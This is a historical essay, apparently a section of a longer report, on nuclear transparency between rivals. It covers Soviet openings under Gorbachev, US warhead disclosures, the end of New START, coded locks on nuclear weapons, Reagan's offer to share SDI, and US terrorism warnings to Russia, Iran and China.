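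Soviet admirals kept meeting the Americans through the worst years of the 1980s, but China has repeatedly cancelled talks to show displeasure. China cut off most military contacts in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House visited Taiwan. President Xi agreed to restore them in November 2023. Winkler suggests that the 1972 agreement carried more weight because Warner and Gorshkov signed it on behalf of their governments, while the Chinese arrangements bind only the two defence ministries.

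Beijing believes transparency favours the stronger side. American ships and aircraft patrol near China's coast, and China has little interest in making those patrols safer because that might encourage more of them. China also worries that notice of its missile tests would tell American intelligence when to watch. A country with few nuclear missiles depends more on hiding them. Chinese officials prefer to be open about their intentions, above all their promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and think the countries with the largest arsenals should reveal numbers before China does.

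Khrushchev had a similar reason to refuse Open Skies in 1955. But the argument gets weaker as China's arsenal grows, and a promise about intentions is hard to check.

China sometimes gives notice of missile launches. It has had a launch notification agreement with Russia since 2009, and it told the United States and several other countries before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024. After China tested a submarine-launched missile in July 2026, the United States and 40 other countries called on governments to give at least 24 hours' notice of launches. Global Times' *China rejects US-led statement on missile test notification, warns against ‘political manipulation’* (2026) reports that Li Chijiang, China's disarmament ambassador, described his country's notices as goodwill that others should not exploit. China apparently wants notice to remain a favour it can withdraw.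 If a government discloses something once, others may treat further disclosure as an obligation, which gives a cautious government a reason not to start.

### Publishing the number of warheads

On 3 May 2010 the United States announced that it had 5,113 nuclear warheads in its stockpile as of September 2009, not counting retired ones waiting to be taken apart. It also published totals for every year back to 1962. The government updated the figures until the first Trump administration stopped releasing them. In October 2021 the Biden administration reported 3,750 warheads as of September 2020, and in July 2024 it reported 3,748 as of September 2023.

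Britain followed within weeks in 2010, disclosing a ceiling of 225 warheads in total. In 2021 it raised the ceiling to 260 and stopped publishing the number of warheads it kept ready for use. Russia and China have never published their totals. Outside analysts put China's stockpile at about 240 warheads in 2010, and AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts it at more than 600 now.

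The American disclosure therefore failed to set an example for Russia and China, the two countries that mattered most. It seems to have done the United States very little harm, since a total reveals neither designs nor locations, and there is no good evidence that it caused China's build-up. But it was a poor way to reassure a rival, because independent analysts had already estimated the stockpile quite accurately, and Russia and China could not count the warheads in storage. A hostile United States could have published the same number just as easily. American officials also had a different audience in mind when they announced the 2010 figure at a conference where countries without nuclear weapons were pressing for disarmament.

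### What survived the end of New START

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces and required much more disclosure than any stockpile announcement. Every six months the two governments exchanged figures for their missiles, bombers and deployed warheads, and each could make up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. That May the United States published its own totals anyway, including 1,419 deployed warheads, and urged Russia to do the same. Russia did not, and the United States soon responded by withholding more of its own information.

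The data exchange had stopped almost three years before New START expired on 5 February 2026. The launch and exercise notices continued because separate agreements from 1988 and 1989 require them. Russia's foreign ministry said in August 2026 that Russia still sends launch notices to the United States on a reciprocal basis, according to the Russian state outlet RT. These notices help each side recognise a test, but they don't reveal how many warheads the other has. Each side can still count silos and submarines by satellite, but not the warheads inside a missile.

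New START was not quickly replaced. In the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, recorded just after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed reports of an informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. After those six months, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that the two governments were not holding talks. On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms-control negotiations, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

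## The Soviet Union's unilateral openings, 1985 to 1991

Between 1985 and 1991 Mikhail Gorbachev's government paused nuclear tests, let foreigners into secret military sites and began pulling troops out of eastern Europe, usually without an agreement that the United States would respond. The arms race wound down in the same years, so these steps are the best historical support for disclosing to a rival first. But they are hard to interpret, because the Soviet economy was failing and the government was hiding a huge germ-weapons programme the whole time.

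### Osgood's strategy

The American psychologist Charles Osgood had described a similar approach in 1962. He thought that each side in the Cold War was waiting for the other to concede something first, and that either could end the wait by acting alone. He called his strategy GRIT, for graduated reciprocation in tension reduction. The magazine Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes his rules for unilateral steps, which come to this:

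- Begin with small risks, and take bigger ones only as the opponent responds.
- Vary the steps, using science, culture, trade and law as well as weapons.
- Don't let the opponent predict what the next step will be.
- Be sincere, because allies and enemies will soon notice if you are not.
- Announce each step in advance as part of a deliberate policy, and invite the opponent to answer in some form.
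- Keep going for a long time, even without a response or when a crisis breaks out elsewhere.

Matthew Bunn adds in *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (Belfer Center, 2013) that each step had to be small and reversible enough to be safe but large enough to convince the opponent that something had changed. Kydd's model, decades later, put limits on this tradeoff between safety and persuasiveness.

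President Kennedy seemed to prove Osgood right in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Five days later Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers, and by August the two countries and Britain had signed a treaty banning all but underground tests. Bunn says Kennedy knew Osgood's book. But McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said he had not heard of GRIT at the time and that Kennedy had planned nothing beyond the first speech. Both leaders had also recently been through the Cuban missile crisis. The exchange of gestures had slowed by the autumn, as West Germany objected and an American election approached.

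### A pause in testing, and a way to check it

Gorbachev's first big step was a halt to nuclear tests, which began on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima. Reagan refused to join, saying that the United States had fallen behind in developing advanced weapons, and instead invited Soviet observers to watch a test in Nevada, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan not ready yet* (1985). In December Gorbachev offered to admit American inspectors if the United States stopped testing too. *Time* reported that the administration, which had treated the pause as a propaganda ploy, now began to listen. The White House still refused to stop testing, saying in a statement kept by the Reagan Library (1985) that the Soviet Union had ended an earlier pause with some 40 explosions in a few weeks and that the United States needed tests to keep its weapons reliable.

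The Soviet Union gave up fairly little by pausing its tests. In *The Politics of Verification*, van der Vink and Paine (1993) count 61 Soviet underground explosions from 1984 to 1987 and 62 American ones, even though the Soviets tested nothing for 19 of those months. They could also resume at any time, and did so in February 1987. American analysts at FBIS (1986), a government service that monitored foreign broadcasts, thought Gorbachev had extended the pause mainly to encourage Reagan's critics in the West. The main obstacle, however, was Reagan's wish to keep testing, which no amount of Soviet openness could have removed.

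Verification was easier to improve. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismometers around each country's main nuclear test site. By the end of August, American and Soviet seismologists were running three stations in Kazakhstan, each about 200 kilometres from the Semipalatinsk test site. Thomas Cochran, the NRDC physicist who negotiated the project, described its limits in a talk published as *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (1987). Once Soviet testing resumed, a military officer flew to each station before every explosion and sealed the instruments until the next day. Delays in restarting them kept the stations off about half the time. Cochran thought this was acceptable because the project aimed to show that such stations could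 detect secret tests. He also noted that the shutdowns gave the Americans advance notice of the official ones.

The stations could also help settle the American government's accusation, made since 1981, that the Soviet Union was probably testing bombs above the 150-kiloton limit in a 1974 treaty. Officials estimated the bombs' power from the size of the seismic waves, but hot rock deep under Nevada weakens such waves, unlike the cooler rock under Kazakhstan. An 80-kiloton American test in Alaska looked like 300 kilotons when analysts applied the formula for Nevada. Van der Vink and Paine say officials corrected for only about half of this effect. With instruments in Kazakhstan, scientists could record Nevada explosions of known power and measure the difference directly.

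Nearby stations also pick up more kinds of wave, which provide more ways to estimate a test's yield. Combining *Z* independent methods, each accurate to within a factor of *K*, gives an uncertainty factor of *K* raised to the power 1/√*Z*. For a 150-kiloton test, one method accurate to within a factor of 2 could give a yield anywhere from 75 to 300 kilotons. Two such methods reduce the factor to about 1.6, and three to about 1.5.

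Cochran's early results were consistent with Soviet compliance. But the Reagan administration refused to let visiting Soviet seismologists see the American stations unless they first watched a nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, which measures an explosion with a cable buried beside it. When the two governments tried CORRTEX together in Nevada in 1988, it measured the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit, while Soviet seismologists estimated 140. In 1990 the Bush administration stopped calling Soviet violations "likely", and the Senate approved the treaty. Cochran and Paine both worked for the NRDC and were not neutral about Washington's motives, but a 1988 study for Congress also found that well-calibrated seismic methods could be about as good as CORRTEX.

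### Visitors at secret sites

*Reference note*, a Soviet memorandum from February 1987, shows how officials weighed opening a laser complex at Sary Shagan, in Kazakhstan, to American visitors. American officials had said that the complex could destroy satellites. Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, wrote in the memorandum that its power was thousands of times too low for that, and proposed letting a few American scientists and journalists see for themselves. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, was partly in favour, but worried that the Pentagon would point to the size of the buildings as evidence of what the Soviets would do later. The air defence commander opposed the visit because the visitors might guess future plans.

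The visit finally took place in July 1989. The Americans agreed with Velikhov about the laser, and the space analyst John Pike told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that the threat had been "wildly inflated". The Pentagon was asking for $94.5 million that year for anti-satellite weapons, partly because of Soviet capabilities. That December, in one of the few cases where the United States reciprocated a Soviet opening, a Soviet delegation came to California to tour an American missile-defence laser. *Soviet Officials Arrive to Tour Laser Facility* (Los Angeles Times, 1989) describes this as the first such visit by a Soviet official.

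An earlier visit, to a half-built radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, had more awkward results. The Reagan administration said the radar broke the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and was meant to guide missile defences. In September 1987 three Democratic congressmen, four congressional aides and two scientists spent four hours there, took about 1,000 photographs and brought home samples of the concrete. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987) reported that they found shoddy building work and no protection against a nuclear blast, and concluded that the radar did not yet violate the treaty. The State Department called the visit "a small but welcome step" but repeated the accusation.

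The State Department was right about the violation. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, and this one was deep inside the Soviet Union. In the autumn of 1989 Moscow admitted the breach, and Fisher (1989), in *What If Moscow Has Its Own SDI?*, promptly demanded that it confess to a secret missile-defence programme as well. The congressmen had been able to check how strong the building was, but they had relied on their hosts to tell them its purpose, and the hosts had misled them by saying it was for tracking satellites.

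The Soviet government also disclosed its chemical weapons. It had never publicly admitted having any until April 1987, a British defence minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1987). In October it showed them to more than 130 people from 45 countries at Shikhany, a military site on the Volga. *Information on the Presentation at the Shikhany Military Facility* (Conference on Disarmament, 1987), the official Soviet account, describes 19 kinds of munition and gives the weight and poison of each. Officers handed out the chemical formulas and destroyed a bomb filled with the nerve agent sarin while the visitors watched.

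NZPA-AFP's *Display of Soviet chemical weapons* reported that some Western officers doubted they had seen everything, and that the weapons on show generally dated from the 1950s. The officers' doubts were justified, because Soviet chemists were secretly developing a new family of nerve agents, later known as Novichok, partly at Shikhany itself, and the display included none of them.

In December the United States began producing new binary chemical weapons, which mix two less dangerous substances to make a lethal one. It had planned to do so for years, so the display did not provoke the production, but it did not prevent it either. The same month, Moscow announced that its stockpile was no more than 50,000 tonnes. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Disclose Size of Chemical Arms Stockpile* said that Western diplomats saw the announcement as a possible concession to American demands for more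 openness. In October, NZPA-AFP had given a figure of more than 500,000 tonnes. The two numbers may not have measured the same thing, but Soviet secrecy had made it easy to exaggerate. In 1990 the two countries agreed to stop production and destroy most of their stocks.

### Tanks from Germany and a warhead at Yalta

On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops, about a tenth. He would also withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband six tank divisions. The West could watch the tanks leave by satellite, and under the Stockholm Document its inspectors could already visit Soviet exercises. The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* pointed out that the cuts would still leave the Soviet Union with more than twice as many troops as the United States,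 and suggested that Moscow was running short of recruits anyway.

The CIA had not expected Gorbachev to announce unilateral cuts. According to an estimate from November 1988, published in Savranskaya and Blanton's *Reagan, Gorbachev and Bush at Governor's Island* (2008), the Soviets preferred to trade cuts through negotiation. On the day of the speech, the CIA's chief Soviet analyst, Doug MacEachin, was telling senators that stories of very large cuts were "totally unfounded" when the news arrived. President-elect Bush told Gorbachev that afternoon that he would need a little time. His national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, thought the speech was largely rhetorical and feared that good feeling would make the West less vigilant. Savranskaya and Blanton believe this caution wasted at least a year in which much larger reductions were possible. They make a good case that Gorbachev wanted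 those reductions, but it is less clear that his generals would have agreed to them.

Gorbachev was open about the cuts but not about how much the military cost. A month before the speech, he told the Politburo that the country spent more than twice as much as the United States on its military, and that if it published this, "all our new thinking and our new foreign policy will go to hell". He apparently wanted to make the cuts first and publish the figures afterwards. In 1989 he announced a defence budget about four times the old official figure, though most Western analysts thought this was still too low.

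On 5 July 1989, the Soviet Union let American scientists measure the radiation from a live nuclear warhead aboard the cruiser *Slava*, off Yalta in the Black Sea. The NRDC and the Soviet Academy were testing whether detectors could verify a ban on nuclear cruise missiles at sea. In *The Black Sea Experiment*, Cochran (2011) recalls that a KGB officer stood over the team to enforce a ten-minute limit, which they stretched to about 24 minutes by adding setup time. Their detector worked from 70 centimetres away, while Soviet helicopters detected the warhead's neutrons from about 70 metres. Cochran later learned that the Soviets used such helicopters to count warheads on American ships.

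Yuli Khariton, who ran one of the Soviet weapons laboratories, had objected strenuously, but Gorbachev overruled him. Cochran's team concluded that nobody could work out a design from so little data, but Khariton had a point, because scientists at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory deduced the warhead's general type by comparing the readings with American designs. Cochran thinks China may have done the same. He doubts that this harmed the Soviet Union, though he is judging his own experiment. The disclosure also served Soviet interests, since Moscow was trying to limit American cruise missiles at sea and the US Navy argued that no one could verify such limits.

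Washington had opposed the experiment. Afterwards Cochran told General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that the Soviets seemed ready to take short-range nuclear weapons off their surface ships if the Americans did too. Powell rejected the idea in December 1989. He said that storing the weapons ashore did not suit how the navy operated, that reloading them in a crisis might send an alarming signal, and that there was no effective way to verify the change.

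### The matched withdrawals of 1991

Less than two years later the United States did it anyway. On 27 September 1991 Bush announced that it would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and warheads for short-range ground-launched missiles, and remove short-range nuclear weapons from its ships and attack submarines. He did not wait for an agreement, but challenged the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev announced similar steps on 5 October and added a one-year halt to nuclear tests. Bush and Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, announced further cuts in January 1992. Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, notes that the American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, the steepest drop in so short a time.

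This looks very much like Osgood's strategy, and here the stronger side went first. Powell's verification problem remained, and neither government could inspect the other's warheads, but the danger had changed. Hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, the Soviet Union was breaking up, and Bush wanted its scattered warheads under guard while someone was still in charge to collect them. The Americans also had little use left for short-range weapons in a united Germany. Later American governments complained that Russia had not kept all its promises, and without inspections nobody could settle the matter.

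Other governments responded to the test halt this time. France suspended its own tests in April 1992, and that autumn the US Congress imposed a nine-month pause against Bush's wishes. Meanwhile, Yeltsin had quietly ordered preparations for two to four tests in case the moratorium ended, according to van der Vink and Paine.

### Which steps changed American minds

Kydd's model of reassurance helps to explain why Washington dismissed Gorbachev's early steps. A hostile Soviet Union could have paused its nuclear tests in 1985, enjoyed the praise and resumed in 1987. But withdrawing six tank divisions from eastern Europe would have deprived it of forces it needed to invade the West. Kydd therefore treats the big concessions as costly signals, including the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which the Soviets destroyed about twice as many missiles as the Americans, and above all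 Gorbachev's decision not to use force when the communist governments of eastern Europe fell in 1989.

By that standard the site visits were weak signals, since showing Americans a feeble laser would have suited a hostile government as well as a friendly one. The strong signals were almost all acts of restraint, in which the Soviet Union gave something up, so the period is better evidence for unilateral restraint than for unilateral disclosure. Still, the visits and seismometers corrected some inflated estimates and made the promise of inspection in later treaties easier to believe.

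American assumptions also slowed the response. MacEachin told the senators that the CIA had never really looked at the Soviet Union as a political system that might change. Reagan was less rigid than his staff. When Gorbachev proposed in January 1986 to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000, Reagan welcomed the idea, while his arms-control director called it "largely propaganda" (National Security Archive, 2016). American leaders seem to have become convinced that the Cold War was ending mainly when they saw lasting political reform inside the Soviet Union, and they could not have seen that by visiting a radar.

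### Did poverty force the retreat?

Many scholars think Gorbachev had little choice. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) complain that their colleagues had built dozens of complex models of how ideas ended the Cold War but only a few bare accounts of the economic pressures. In their view, Soviet growth had been slowing for years, the military was taking far too much of the economy, and isolation from the world market made it ever harder to keep up with Western technology. On this account, the Soviet Union was retreating because it could not afford to compete, and its openness only made the retreat known to others.

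Forsberg (1999), in *Power, interests and trust*, presents the period as a growth of trust that changes in power alone cannot explain. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, cites Gorbachev and two of his advisers denying that American military strength had intimidated them, though former leaders seldom admit to intimidation. The Soviet documents fit both trust and power as explanations. In the same Politburo discussion, Gorbachev complained about the cost of weapons and talked about building trust.

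Economic decline probably explains most of Gorbachev's wish to cut arms, but not why he let Americans examine a warhead up close. Yuri Andropov, an earlier leader, had much the same stagnant economy, and his government walked out of arms talks in 1983. Khrushchev had hidden the country's weakness behind boasts. Gorbachev let the Americans see more of it, and they did not exploit it by attacking or starting a new build-up. He may have ended the competition sooner, and more safely, than a secretive leader with the same budget would have.

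Gorbachev's disclosures are not enough to show that a leading power should disclose to its rivals, because they mostly revealed that his country was less dangerous than Americans feared.

### The programme Gorbachev kept hidden

Throughout these years the Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of it belonged to Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian network of laboratories and factories that employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. The Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union had signed in 1972, banned such work. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed President Nixon was lying when he announced in 1969 that the United States was unilaterally ending its own programme.

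Soviet officials even used the new openness to conceal the cause of an anthrax outbreak. In 1979, spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. In April 1988, Soviet officials came to the United States with a detailed account of the outbreak that blamed contaminated meat, and some American experts found it plausible.

The deception began to fail in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Bush and the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, confronted Gorbachev privately in 1990. Soviet records show that a senior colleague briefed him on the programme that May, and he probably knew about it earlier. American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Their hosts kept them out of some rooms and described everything as defensive research, but the visitors left convinced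 that the work was offensive.

Biopreparat shows that an honest disclosure about one program can reveal little about others. The Soviets opened the laser site at Sary Shagan because it was less threatening than the Americans feared, but hid the germ laboratories, where the truth was much worse. The laboratories were also easier to hide, because analysts cannot distinguish a weapons plant from a vaccine factory in satellite images. An American who judged the whole Soviet military by what visitors had seen at Sary Shagan would have been badly wrong. It would have been safer to rely only on sites that the visitors chose themselves, or on facts that they could check from outside.

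The other openings were real despite the secret programme. The tanks left, and in July 1991, well after learning about Biopreparat, Bush signed a treaty cutting long-range nuclear weapons. He and Thatcher kept quiet about the programme in public, partly to protect Gorbachev, which limited the damage to trust. Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992 and promised to end it, but Russia has never let foreign inspectors into its main military biological laboratories.

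## Warnings, intelligence and safety technology given to rivals

Gorbachev's openings gave Americans information about Soviet forces. A government can also give a rival information or technology it can use, such as the name of a concert hall that terrorists plan to attack, or a way to stop a stolen warhead from exploding. The record of such disclosures is mixed, even though they ought to be the easiest to make because the giver often benefits when the rival uses them. Rivals have turned down help and ignored warnings, and one apparently passed American intelligence about another country to that country.

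### A lock for nuclear weapons

Around 1960, the Los Alamos physicist Harold Agnew toured NATO bases with a congressional inspection team. At one German airfield they found a plane loaded with working American nuclear bombs, with a foreign pilot in the cockpit and a single young American sentry guarding it with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to take off without permission, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

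The permissive action link, a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right number, was a better answer. A higher headquarters can hold the number. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered these locks for all American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO. A memo by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), lists four purposes for a lock, each harder to achieve than the one before: stopping a lone psychotic, meeting the legal requirement of American control, stopping American or allied troops from firing without orders in a crisis, and making a weapon useless to anyone who seized it. Wiesner thought the available locks would help a good deal with the first and third. They could not fully achieve the fourth, which would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tampered with it. He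 estimated that installing all the locks would take until August 1964 and cost about $23 million.

Some of the first locks only covered the socket for the bomb's arming plug, and a patient thief could have worked around them. Engineers later buried the lock deep inside the warhead, so that forcing it or entering too many wrong codes would disable the weapon. This made the locks harder to share. The idea of a coded lock is easy to explain, but building one that a thief cannot bypass requires knowing how a particular warhead's firing circuits work.

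American officials wanted the Soviet Union to learn about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Soviet locks would make Americans safer even if the Soviet government was hostile, because a Soviet officer who launched a missile without orders would kill Americans. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the locks in a public speech at the University of Michigan, which officials hoped Soviet leaders would notice. He explained roughly what the locks did, but not how to build them.

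Soviet engineers could design and test a lock themselves, so they could be sure it contained no American tricks without having to trust McNaughton. The speech did the United States little harm, though it told the Soviets that some American weapons would be useless if the code never arrived. The Soviet Union later had coded locks of its own, but it is uncertain how much the speech contributed, since Soviet leaders already had strong reasons to keep nuclear weapons out of their officers' control.

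Better locks on nuclear weapons do not always make a crisis safer. American commanders resisted the locks at first, then accepted them partly because they could send locked weapons to more places during a crisis without losing control of them. A rival with good locks might likewise disperse its weapons more widely.

### Why China and Pakistan did not get the same help

In the 1990s China asked for help with locks for its nuclear weapons, and the Clinton administration refused for fear of revealing too much about warhead design. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials worried that terrorists might seize a Pakistani weapon. The United States spent about $100 million on Pakistan's nuclear security over the next six years, but the money went to things like helicopters, night-vision equipment and training rather than locks. American officials again feared revealing too much, and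 they faced legal obstacles to helping a country outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty with its warheads. Pakistani officials, for their part, worried that American locks might contain a hidden switch that would let Washington disable their weapons.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding tries to explain the difference in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), which uses archives and interviews to compare American dealings with the Soviet Union, China, Pakistan and post-Soviet Russia. Ding argues that whether the United States helps depends on the technology itself, as well as on how great the danger is and how good relations are. A government can pass on a simple safety idea without detailed design knowledge, as McNaughton did. Sharing a complex lock also requires know-how that engineers pick up by working together, which risks exposing each side's designs. Governments will accept that risk only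 if their scientists have already built up trust.

*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) gives Russia in the 1990s as an example of how nuclear cooperation between rivals can succeed. American and Russian weapons scientists visited each other's laboratories, worked together for years on securing nuclear material, and even exchanged information on warhead safety under a 1994 agreement. The Americans had less contact with China. According to the paper, China came late to nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety and was eager to learn from the Americans, who led in all three. But in 1999 a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and contact between the two countries' weapons laboratories largely stopped.

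Ding's explanation fits these few cases well, but the politics changed along with the technology. Russia in 1994 was a poor country that Washington hoped to befriend. If the Soviet Union had asked for an advanced lock in 1983, the Reagan administration would surely have refused, even if the scientists had been old friends. Trust between scientists also needs some protection from their governments. In 2016 China and the United States opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. NTI (2026), an American group that works to reduce nuclear risks, reports that rivalry has since derailed official cooperation, though unofficial experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026.

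RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is similarly cautious about AI. It cites the nuclear locks as a precedent for making a competitor safer, but suggests that sharing procedures for managing risks and reporting incidents may be wiser than sharing technical methods that could also make Chinese AI more capable.

### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

Reagan said repeatedly that the United States would share the results of his Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) with the Soviet Union. SDI, announced in 1983, was a research programme for shooting down nuclear missiles, partly from space. In a July 1986 letter to Gorbachev, Reagan proposed that a country wishing to deploy such defences would first have to offer a plan for sharing their benefits and abolishing ballistic missiles.

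Reagan seems to have meant it. According to the Nuclear Museum's history of the Reykjavik summit, he thought of SDI as a shield that could replace the threat of retaliation, but Gorbachev feared that it would give the United States an advantage if it struck first. A poor shield is more useful to an attacker than to a victim. Suppose Norland and Sudria have 1,000 warheads each, and Norland has a shield that can stop 100. If Sudria attacks with everything, the shield barely helps. But if Norland attacks first and destroys 900 of Sudria's warheads, the shield can stop the remaining 100.

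Sharing would not have fully solved this problem. If Sudria had the same shield, each country might hope to strike first and escape the consequences. That is one reason Reagan tied sharing to the abolition of ballistic missiles, which made his promise depend on a second, even more ambitious one.

At Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev told Reagan that he could not take seriously the offer to share SDI, the planned American missile shield. The United States would not sell his country oil equipment or even dairy machinery, he said, so giving it SDI would amount to a second American revolution. He had good reason to doubt the offer, because Reagan was promising to hand over a technology that did not yet exist, years after leaving office, and a later president could refuse. The Pentagon would also have had strong reason to object, since the Soviets might have studied the shield to learn how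 to get missiles past it. Smaller, earlier transfers might have made the promise more believable, but American export policy was becoming more restrictive.

The summit broke down over SDI testing. In the last session, according to the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), Reagan offered to stay in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty for ten years while continuing the research and testing it permitted. Gorbachev wanted to confine tests to the laboratory. He later wrote, as quoted by Christopher Klein, that he could not abolish weapons on Earth while "opening an arms race in space". Politburo notes described by the National Security Archive show that he had largely accepted Reagan's wording on research by 30 October. By then it was too late for a deal. He probably shifted because he had come to fear SDI less, since there is little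 sign that he ever believed the promise to share it.

Soviet engineers could immediately use the idea in McNaughton's modest speech, but Reagan's offer required Gorbachev to rely on American goodwill for a decade or more.

### The duty to warn

American intelligence agencies also warn rivals about terrorist attacks. They began to emphasize this more after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in Africa in 1998, killing mostly Kenyans. In July 2015 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, turned the practice into a formal "duty to warn". It applies when an agency learns of a threat to kill, seriously injure or kidnap someone. The intended victim need not be American, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agencies Have a “Duty to Warn” Endangered Persons* (2015). Agencies can stay silent if a warning would unduly endanger their staff, sources, methods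 or operations.

The duty to warn worked well in St Petersburg. In December 2017 the CIA warned Russia about a group planning attacks there, including one on the Kazan Cathedral, and Russia's security service, the FSB, arrested the suspects. Putin telephoned Trump to thank him, and did so again after another American tip led to arrests in December 2019. In both cases the FSB could check most of what it was told by following the suspects and searching their homes.

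Putin's gratitude did not improve the broader relationship between the United States and Russia. The day after his first call, the Trump administration published a national security strategy that named Russia and China as challengers to American power. Three months later, the administration expelled 60 Russian officials over the poisoning of a former Russian spy in England.

Two warnings in 2024 did not prevent the attacks. In one case, American officials told Iran in January that the Islamic State was planning attacks there. Two suicide bombers then killed at least 95 people in Kerman, at a ceremony for Qasem Soleimani, the general whom the United States had killed in 2020. According to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal, American officials said the warning was specific enough that it might have helped Iran stop the bombers. It is not clear whether Iran added any security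 at the ceremony. Relations did not improve, and before the end of January a militia backed by Iran had killed three American soldiers in Jordan.

On 6 March 2024 the United States warned Russia that the Islamic State might attack the Crocus City Hall, a concert venue on the edge of Moscow. One American official said that the warning also covered a synagogue, and the next day the FSB announced that it had stopped an attack on a synagogue in the city. The same day, the American embassy told US citizens to avoid large gatherings for 48 hours. A cloakroom attendant at the concert hall later said that managers had briefed the staff and that security checks had become stricter and included dogs. On 19 March Putin called the Western warnings "outright blackmail" meant to destabilise Russian society. Three days later, gunmen killed more than 140 people at the hall and met no significant resistance.

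The Russian authorities did use the warning at first, despite what Putin said. Sergei Naryshkin, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, complained afterwards that it had been too general to identify the attackers. His complaint was partly fair. According to a New York Times account reproduced in the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *U.S. Intelligence Warning to Moscow Named Specific Target of Attack*, the warning named the right place but suggested that the attack would come within days. Some American officials guessed that the FSB relaxed when no attack came.

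Even a sensible official might have relaxed after two quiet days. If the official initially thought the warning was as likely to be right as wrong, and that a real plot had an 80% chance of surfacing within two days, the chance that the warning was right would have fallen from 50% to about 17%. The gunmen attacked almost two weeks after the 48 hours ended. Police in Moscow had to guard a building for as long as they believed the American warning, whereas police in St Petersburg had people to arrest.

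Putin's remarks probably didn't encourage them to keep believing the warning. After it proved accurate, the Russian government accused Ukraine and the United States of involvement in the attack. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Crocus City Hall Concert Attack* (2024) argues that the Kremlin took the warning itself as proof. White House spokesman John Kirby ruled out wider security cooperation with Russia that week.

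Warnings can fail for reasons other than distrust. In 2011 the FSB told American officials that Tamerlan Tsarnaev, a U.S. resident, was following extremist groups. The Americans looked into him and decided he was not a threat. In 2013 he and his brother bombed the Boston Marathon, killing three people. A government review later found that American officials had not followed up the warning properly, according to Newsday (2024).

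These cases support the claim that a government can save lives in a hostile country without first repairing relations with it. They don't support the hope that useful warnings will gradually make rivals trust each other, and Kirby and his colleagues do not seem to have expected that.

### What China did with American intelligence

In November 2021, after its intelligence agencies saw Russian forces gathering around Ukraine, the United States warned China that Russia might invade. Some US officials thought President Xi was the one leader who might talk Putin out of it. A few days after Biden and Xi held a video summit, White House officials met Qin Gang, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, for more than an hour and a half. They described the Russian troops and armoured units encircling Ukraine, threatened severe sanctions against Russia, and argued that a war would also hurt China's trade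 and reputation.

American and Chinese officials met about half a dozen times over three months, according to the fullest account, a New York Times article reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *U.S. officials repeatedly urged China to help avert war in Ukraine*. American officials spoke to Qin at least three more times, and Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, raised the subject twice with Wang Yi, the foreign minister. The Chinese officials replied each time that they did not expect an invasion. The last meeting took place on 23 February 2022, hours before the invasion began.

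After one exchange in December, American agencies obtained intelligence that China had passed the information to Russia. *US sought China's help to avoid Ukraine invasion* (Fromer, 2022) cites a senior Biden administration official who said that the Chinese had described the warning as an American attempt to divide China and Russia, and had said they would not try to dissuade Russia from invading. The evidence is secret and the officials who described it are anonymous. The Chinese embassy did not answer the charge and said only that China had long promoted a political settlement in Ukraine.

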